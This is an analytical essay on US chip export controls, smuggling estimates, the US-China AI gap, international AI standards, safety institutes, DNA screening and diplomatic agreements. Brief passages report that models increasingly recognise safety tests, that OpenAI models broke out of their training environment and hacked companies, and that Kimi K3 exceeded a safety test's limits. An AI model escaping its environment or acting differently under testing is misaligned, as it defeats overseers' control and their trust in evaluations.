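Until late 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips abroad that it couldn't legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This left a large gap in controls meant to limit who could train frontier models, though it had made sense when cloud computing mostly meant hosting websites.

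The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026).

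According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The data centre itself can be anywhere. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a Norwegian operator that bought chips to serve local banks would need a licence before switching them to a large Chinese customer.

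Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Department thinks the risk of buyers passing chips on to China is unusually high in these five countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it. An Associated Press story from 16 November, carried by ABC News, had described it as already in force, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave a date 90 days away. The 90 days are a grace period for data centres that already served such customers above the threshold, which have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

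The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and, in five months, the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing without a licence to train a model that was impressive in early 2025, but not one close to the frontier of late 2026. It could rent smaller amounts in several places to serve customers, but combining them for one training run would be harder because the rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole.

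The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This spares an ordinary commercial use, but the same chips can train a recommendation system or a language model. An operator who wants to help a customer evade the rule, or who prefers not to look closely, could accept a false description of the work. The rule requires data centres to check who owns and controls their customers, and it demands "robust due diligence" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Officials in Washington can require these checks more easily than they can verify them.

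### Limits on access to frontier models

Chips matter here because they are used to build models, so the US government has also tried to restrict the models themselves. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of some advanced closed models, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied to companies that wanted to send the weights abroad, for example to a foreign data centre. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

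Most foreign users don't need a model's weights, because they send a request to a server and get an answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that such use is not an export if the user can't download the software or receive its code, as Wiley explains. China made the same distinction in the export controls it proposed in October 2026.

The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that Washington could put export controls on particular models at very short notice. It lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to tell whether it slowed anyone down. But it gave foreign customers a reason to worry about depending on American models, and some of them can turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no one can withdraw.

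Companies have set more lasting limits than the government has. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in 2025. Chinese developers can get around these limits too. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, can copy some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the computing that produced them.

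### How many chips reach China anyway

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its 90 percent confidence interval is wide, running from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first adds up public allegations of chips diverted from legal channels, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts that total for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how many chips each might sell in a year, then adds chips that buyers smuggled in for themselves.

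| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion | 2024–2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | 2024–2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |

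The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median guess is 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If all the allegations were true, 80 percent detection would imply a total of 375,000, and 10 percent would imply 3 million.

Two cases make up about nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 may be in China, or there may be a more ordinary explanation. Without Megaspeed, the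 alleged total would fall to about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

The two estimates that seem to support Epoch AI's are not independent of it. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its resale estimate. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates share the error.

Other investigators have traced particular routes without trying to estimate a total. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers with no credentials supplied the chips as part of larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million,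 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

Those shipments would have held fewer than 500 chips at the price the universities paid, about $30,000 each. That is a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate, and C4ADS is almost certain that its counts fall well short of the true total, so its evidence is more useful for showing who gets the chips than how many. Export controls can leave China short of chips overall and still fail to keep a few hundred from a defence laboratory. A few hundred are enough to run an open-weight model or train a specialised one.

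### China's share of computing and Huawei's output

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much computing China has. The alleged 300,000 H100-equivalents were about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. The median of 660,000 was about 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million.

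| Smuggled, in H100-equivalents | China's total | Smuggled share | China's share of the world's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 8–9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 13% |

Even if smuggling was at the top of the range, China had only about an eighth of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. This is the best evidence that the controls limit something. That share doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, so the computing they could use was larger.

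Huawei's output is harder to estimate. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 150,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 was the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, so by these figures smugglers supplied about three times as much computing power as Huawei. But Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and some analysts put Huawei's production several times higher, partly because it could still use dies it had obtained from TSMC. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

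Chinese chips are improving more slowly than Nvidia's. Nvidia's B200 has three times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's 910C. Huawei's plans for early 2026 included the Ascend 950PR, whose published speed implies a TPP of about 8,000, lower than the 910C's. Even so, the 950PR may be cheaper to make and better at running models, and Huawei can connect many weak chips into one powerful system. But that takes more chips and electricity, and Huawei's factories are short of advanced equipment and memory.

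### How much of the lag the controls explain

At the end of 2026, Chinese models were about three months behind in general ability and perhaps half a year behind in hacking. Given China's share of computing power, one would expect a much larger gap.

A simple model shows why. Suppose American developers have k times as much computing as Chinese ones, and the effective computing of both grows by a factor of r each year. Chinese developers then reach today's American level after ln k / ln r years. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate cited earlier, and each side's chips become 2.5 times as powerful in total, r is 7.5. With ten times as much computing on the American side, the lag would be:

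ln 10 / ln 7.5 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 14 months

A three-month lag would correspond to an American advantage in computing of only about 1.7 to 1, and a six-month lag to 2.7 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, but at any plausible growth rate, Chinese developers perform as if they had far more computing than their country's share suggests.

There are several likely reasons. American companies spread their chips over many products and hundreds of millions of users, so a Chinese company can devote a larger fraction of its chips to a single model. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad, learned from published research and trained on the answers of American models. They have become very efficient as well. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff. Benchmarks may also overstate their models' abilities, since a model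 that has learned from a stronger one can match it on familiar tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. That might be why the gap in hacking is wider.

The controls probably explain some of what remains. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The company had little to gain from admitting this. A shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, and the score of its best model doesn't measure either.

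Defenders of the controls can fairly argue that the lag would be shorter without them, and might even be zero. Opponents can answer that China was years behind before October 2022 and has caught up under the controls. Neither argument is conclusive, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited Nvidia chips, and the controls changed four or five times. A reasonable guess is that the controls account for a few months of delay, and for a larger share of the gap in how widely each country can use its models.

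### Why controls might defeat themselves

The strongest objection to the controls is that they help create a Chinese chip industry that will make them useless. In 2022 Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, and Huawei struggled to persuade Chinese companies to rewrite their software for a worse chip. Switching became much more attractive once Washington could cut off Nvidia's chips at any time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang has a reason to overstate the loss, since Nvidia wants to sell to China, but Beijing's treatment of the H20 suggests he was right that Nvidia's share was falling.

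However, China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. Chip controls helped that industry by giving Chinese designers more customers, while equipment controls slowed it by denying Chinese factories the best equipment. Equipment controls are therefore easier to defend than chip controls.

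The value of export controls also depends on timing. If China will need ten years to match Nvidia's chips with or without the controls, Washington loses little by restricting sales in the meantime. If the controls shorten those ten years to six, they reduce China's capability now but make it more independent later. People who expect AI to become dangerous within a few years have more reason to accept that tradeoff than people who expect a long competition.

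### Bargaining power or grievance

China's complaints at the 2024 AI talks show how much it resents the controls. They also give Washington something to offer. The earlier game shows how this could help. Without chips in the bargain, the detection threshold was 11 percent. Suppose China also received chips worth 1 a year while it complied, and lost them once inspectors detected a breach. Cheating would still gain it 2 in the first year, but detection would now cost it 3 in every later year instead of 2. With the same discount factor of 0.9, the threshold falls:

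2 ≤ p × 3 × 0.9/0.1, or p ≥ 7.4 percent

If China used those years to stockpile chips, it would do better in a later race. If this raised its racing payoff from 1 to 2, the loss from detection would fall back to 2 a year and the threshold would return to 11 percent, the same as without the chips. Access that can be ended quickly, such as rented computing, is therefore a better bargaining tool than chips that China can keep.

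Washington has so far used export controls mainly to bargain over trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in talks that also covered China's rare earth exports. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies to the firms they own. China replied with sweeping controls on rare earths, and within weeks both governments suspended their measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the American suspension until 10 January 2027.

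These exchanges show that controls can produce concessions, but also that China can retaliate and that the bargaining can weaken enforcement. In November 2026, ABC News reported, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments defended their handling of the case, saying an investigation had begun in 2024 and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

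Washington's bargaining power lies in what China asks for. China turned away Nvidia's H20 chips, but the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips. China seems to value the ability to make its own chips more than finished American products. Washington is least willing to sell what would give China that ability, so the two sides may find few trades that both would accept.

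Resentment of the controls has not prevented every agreement. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons came two years after the first chip controls, and the understanding on military AI came in the same month as the rule on remote access. But those agreements were shallow. A deep limit on training would be harder to combine with the controls, because China would be promising to stop while the United States kept it from catching up. A deal on training would probably have to cover the controls too.

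### Strain with third countries

China didn't consent to the November rule, and neither did Malaysia or Brazil. Under the exemption for American companies, an American firm building a data centre in Malaysia can get chips by filing reports, while a Malaysian firm building nearby has to wait for a licence. Governments that want their own AI industry will notice this unequal treatment. According to Stan, the Commerce Department has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

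Complaints of this kind have already ended one policy, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers with different access to chips. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry, partners and allies before the Trump administration dropped it. The new rule annoys fewer countries, but Washington needs the help of those it does annoy. American agents checked Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police, for example. If Singapore refused to cooperate, the United States would have to rely on paperwork from the companies it suspects.

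Dependence on foreign chips can also make a country cooperate, as when the Emirati company G42 agreed to give up its Huawei equipment. This leverage worked better than most attempts to influence China because the United Arab Emirates can't build a chip industry of its own. It would work less well if Huawei had enough good chips to export.

### Delaying a capability and governing its use

Suppose a Chinese model that can break into hospital networks arrives six months later because of the controls. Software makers could use the time to fix the flaws it would exploit, which might prevent a good deal of harm. But the controls don't require the model's developer to test it, add safeguards or keep the weights private. If the developer publishes the weights, criminals anywhere can run the model on a few dozen chips, far below any threshold in the rules.

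Export controls also can't make an army keep a human in charge of its weapons, or stop a police force from using the chips it already has to track protesters. They may even increase the share of chips that go to such uses, since a government short of computing is likely to supply its military before its hospitals. And they don't restrict American developers, whose losing control of an AI system would be just as dangerous if every Chinese company were years behind.

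Remote access comes closest to serving both aims. The operator of a data centre can identify its customers, watch how much computing they use and disconnect them, none of which is possible once the chips are in China. A licence can carry conditions, so Washington could let Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing if they test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Each company could accept this offer without Beijing signing anything. The offer would become less attractive as Huawei's chips improved, and Beijing could forbid its companies to accept it.

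## Shared technical standards and safety tests

Export controls can slow a rival's developers, but they can't make them test a model before releasing it. Supporters of international governance therefore also argue that states can agree on procedures even when they disagree about rights. For example, China and Germany could agree on how to measure a face scanner's error rate, even though they won't agree on when the police may scan a crowd. Both would gain, since neither wants to buy an inaccurate scanner.

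Shared procedures matter just as much in tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a test network on each try. A laboratory that lets it try once will report a success rate of about 20 percent. A laboratory that gives it ten independent tries and counts any success will report about 89 percent, because 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. If two states agreed not to release models that score above 50 percent but counted tries in these different ways, one would release this model and the other would hold it back.

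### How an AI standard is made

Two private federations of national standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), jointly run SC 42, the main committee for international AI standards. IEC's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* records a unanimous decision, at a meeting in Russia in October 2017, to create the committee. China, Russia and the United States were among the 18 countries in favour. The committee first met in Beijing, under an American chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). The same chair will serve until the end of 2027, and ISO lists the American standards institute as the secretariat. When the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, met in Chengdu in November 2025, it listed 27 participating members, including Russia, Belarus and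 Iran.

Each country has one vote. A government agency casts China's vote, while the American vote comes from a committee of companies and public bodies. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Lockheed Martin, the State Department and the National Security Agency among the committee's participants.

A country usually starts by proposing a subject, an outline and an editor. Two thirds of the participating members that vote have to approve the proposal, and in a large committee at least five have to promise experts. The experts then write drafts and answer comments, often for about three years. The full text passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions. Neither the United States nor China has a veto, but if 27 countries voted, either could block a draft with the support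 of six others.

The records of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 show how countries divide in practice. In October 2024, the committee considered whether to hold ballots on six new projects, according to its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

| Proposed subject | Editor from | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | UK, US | 7 |
| Removing identities from training data | India | US | 1 |
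| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US | 3 |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, UK | 2 |
| Teams of humans and machines | Japan | None | 1 |
| Quality of generative AI's output | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | 4 |

All six projects went forward. The United States objected to one Chinese project and three Indian ones, and China objected to none, so the objections don't look like a contest between democracies and authoritarian states. But the Chinese project drew the most abstentions, perhaps because some countries were wary of China or had doubts about the draft. It seems to have passed its ballot anyway, since SESEC (2025), a European project that monitors Chinese standards, listed it among the texts under development the following year.

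### How a voluntary text becomes binding

The EU's AI Act gives some voluntary standards legal weight. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards, and the European Commission checks that they match the Act before citing them in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity". This means regulators assume the company meets the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

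Buyers can make a standard compulsory for their suppliers, as a health ministry would if it bought AI only from certified companies.

World Trade Organization rules add pressure towards shared standards by requiring members to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese actors have pushed favourable standards through a UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and that the trade rules then give them a justification for imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. The paper nevertheless treats such misuse as an exception.

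### ISO/IEC 42001 in China and the West

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its use of AI. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibility to particular people, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit its own work and correct problems. An outside certifier can check whether it has done so.

Standards Australia (2024) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 within two months of its publication. China issued its own version, *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), as a recommended national standard in November 2024. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) made it a European standard, with British, Dutch, Irish and Swedish editions. Compliance officers in Hangzhou and Dublin can therefore work from essentially the same requirements.

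Companies in both China and the United States have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The Swiss certifier SGS certified the Chinese company OrionStar Robotics in July 2024 (*Issuing China's First ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2024). China Quality Certification Centre certified Alibaba Cloud in August 2024 (*CQC Issued the First Artificial Intelligence Management System Certificate to Alibaba Cloud*, 2024). The American company Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025. These cases show that companies in both countries use the standard, but not how many do or whether it changed what they did. A well-run company may need to change very little to pass, which is another selection effect.

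The standard was probably easy to agree on because it leaves the hardest questions to its users. According to the German edition's summary, in DIN's *Information technology*, it helps an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", which could include selling cameras to a secret police force. The standard also sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Europe wanted more than this for its AI Act, which protects fundamental rights, so CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, on how companies should manage quality under the Act. Digital Policy Alert records its adoption in July 2026 and its entry into force in October. China and Europe thus share a general procedure, and Europe adds its own standard where its law is stricter.

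States could come to share fewer standards and tests. China used to borrow its testing methods from abroad (SESEC, 2026), but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the government was building its own safety benchmark. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which some policy experts thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. China's official plan still calls for global consensus through ISO, IEC and the ITU.

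### Government testing institutes

A network of government AI safety institutes founded in November 2024 has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes China as left out from the start. China formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025, but Singer found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem set up to test frontier models itself. If China had joined the network at that point, it would have had no equivalent testing institute to send.

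The network has run several joint tests. One in early 2025 tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide covers how to choose a benchmark, how to get a model's best performance, and which settings and scoring rules evaluators need to match before comparing results. Differences in these details produced the gap between 20 percent and 89 percent in the example above. The guide is public, so Chinese testers can follow it without joining the network, though it is too new to have changed much.

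Allies have also had trouble cooperating. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute, CAISI, has promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). In October 2026 CGTN's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relayed a British newspaper's report that the Trump administration would again let American developers give Britain early access to their models. China's political system is not the only obstacle to joint testing if even a close ally can lose that access.

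The main objection to including China is that safety methods can make a rival's models more capable. Some methods do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it both safer and more useful. Testers also look for ways to bring out a model's full ability, and one of these, the instruction to "think step by step", improved results so much that some developers built it into their products. A good test of hacking ability also gives developers a target to train towards.

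The paper ranks possible areas of cooperation by risk. Joint testing and shared computing are the riskiest, since partners may learn about each other's models or infrastructure. Written procedures are safer because they mostly record what both sides already know. Research on verification is also fairly safe, although one side could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make such a flaw harder to hide.

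Evaluators can also publish their methods while withholding dangerous details. In a piece that AISI summarises, Canada's institute recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but not its biological or hacking datasets. There is an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

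### Shared scientific reports

The *International AI Safety Report* tries to give governments a common account of the evidence. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second with advice from a panel that China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates helped to nominate. These authoritarian governments stayed involved, while the United States, the leading democracy, commented on drafts but declined to endorse the second edition.

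The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments with different political systems to support it. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing advised its writers, but none of the 18 companies that reviewed it was Chinese. The report also warns that models increasingly recognise safety tests.

The report has had some influence. Tanner and colleagues record experts' remarks that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic) appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's law on frontier developers draws on it. "Law" may be too strong a word for the Chinese documents, since most of those that discuss severe risks are voluntary. A shared vocabulary is useful, but a company holding back a model because of the report would be a much larger effect.

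The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda from May 2025. Its more than 100 contributors came from 11 countries and included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them once in use. They also looked for work that competitors could share without losing an advantage, as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The document did not commit anyone to do or fund anything, and its effect on practice is hard to trace.

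Singapore's role as host fits an argument in Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). Tran argues that if great powers can't verify each other's AI, technically capable countries between them, such as Singapore, South Korea and India, can gain influence by certifying and auditing it. Rival powers might accept an auditor from Singapore more readily than one from the other side. The auditor would still need access to models that their developers guard closely.

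### Shared and contested aims

Governments agree most easily about harms that could hit any of them, such as accidents. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was among the models that later went beyond the limits of a safety test. In September American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Such a system needs an agreed definition of an incident, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a subject for joint work.

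Cooperation on cybercrime is harder. Every government wants to stop gangs that lock hospital computers, but many also hack for intelligence. In November 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry called the cyber risks of AI a common challenge and asked for UN rules, while rejecting a British agency's warning that China would probably use AI frequently for hacking by 2028 (Global Times, *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims*, 2026). Governments also disagree about which acts online are crimes. Human rights groups opposed the UN's 2024 cybercrime convention because it helps governments collect electronic evidence across borders for any crime they punish severely enough, which in some countries includes criticising the government.

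States largely disagree about surveillance, censorship and political policing, which some governments see as keeping public order and others see as abuse. The best-known dispute took place at the ITU, whose members are governments but where companies can also propose standards. China is very active there. *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026), from a Chinese state news site, reports that the chair of the ITU's group on security standards calls China the group's largest partner.

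In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. One draft called for systems to store features such as race and skin colour, and its suggested uses included helping police find people on blacklists. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often turn ITU standards into national policy, so the text could have shaped what their police forces bought. The campaign group Article 19 objected that hardly any specialists in human rights or data protection attended the meetings.

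Critics of such standards fear that a UN agency's approval makes repressive uses look respectable. They are right about this draft, because requiring a product to record race builds in a repressive use. A standard for measuring a scanner's errors doesn't do that, although it could still help an abusive police force choose a better scanner. If democracies stayed away, Chinese companies would write the texts with less opposition. Democracies would do better to support standards on measurement and vote against those that specify whom to watch.

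States with similar values can also write their own rules. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that the Biden administration signed. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, helped negotiate it. China did not, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. The treaty addresses the questions of rights that ISO/IEC 42001 avoids, but it doesn't bind the governments whose surveillance most worries its supporters. Even the states that negotiated it would not accept limits on everything. The treaty excludes national defence, doesn't require parties to apply it to national security work, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies.

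### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Preventing terrorism is a widely shared aim, and voluntary screening of gene-synthesis orders can serve it. Laboratories order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. A careful supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. AI makes screening more important because a model can help someone design a dangerous sequence, but that person still has to obtain the DNA.

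Competing DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. Its members include the American company Twist Bioscience and two companies with large operations in China, GenScript and BGI. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. A 2024 ISO standard also covers screening. Chinese, American and European researchers together developed SecureDNA, a free screening system that encrypts each order so that suppliers don't have to reveal their customers' designs. They tested it on 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

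Screening has changed practice more clearly than the other projects, since suppliers now question or refuse some orders. Suppliers have also cooperated on new threats. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After the software's makers worked on a fix, their programs caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

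Suppliers can ignore a voluntary screening procedure or follow it badly, and a terrorist needs only one supplier that does. In a test described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, splitting and camouflaging the sequences as a competent attacker would, and 36 suppliers sent them. Screening also wouldn't stop a government with a secret weapons programme, because the government could make its own DNA.

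Laws could require all suppliers to screen. In 2024 the United States told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that do. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that the policy be revised within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a revision. If the American and Chinese governments both made screening compulsory, each could test the other's suppliers by placing disguised orders, as the researchers did, without having to rely on the other's inspectors.

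## What the United States, China and other governments have agreed about AI

DNA suppliers and standards bodies can agree on procedures without waiting for diplomats, but only governments can promise to limit what their armies do or to warn each other of accidents. The United States and China made five such promises between 2023 and 2026. All five are political commitments, so no court can enforce them.

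| Agreement | Precision | Cost to the parties | Can outsiders check it? | Known effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Low | Almost none | There is little to check | More summits and a shared scientific report |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | High, but on one decision only | Low | No | None visible |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Low | Almost none | Yes, since talks either happen or don't | A first round of talks in September |
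| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Low | Low until someone has an accident to report | Partly | No known use |
| Understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | Low, and only one side has described it | Low | Hardly at all | None visible |

### From Bletchley to the nuclear statement

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify shared risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. A government could keep this promise without changing its existing policies. Still, the summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which has had some influence on both Chinese and American rules.

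At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers were more specific. They said they would work out at what point a model's risks became severe, for example by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. China took part but did not sign the statement. The added detail may have been one of several reasons, since more governments will generally sign a vague text.

The statement on nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a Chinese state television programme on whether the two countries' AI relations have reached a turning point, reports that they also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States had already adopted the nuclear rule as policy in 2022, so the statement did not require it to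 change anything. China had not made such a pledge before, so its commitment was slightly more significant.

The promise covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly reported that missiles would land in ten minutes and recommended a counterattack, a leader who approved the recommendation would still have kept the promise. Outsiders also can't inspect a nuclear command system to see how much of the work software does. Nuclear powers don't want other countries to write the rules for them, either. When the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in late 2025, the United States and Russia voted against it.

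### The summits of 2026

American and Chinese officials held one round of government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then no more for over two years. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw those talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a specialised discussion of security risks. This helps explain why the two sides sent such different delegations.

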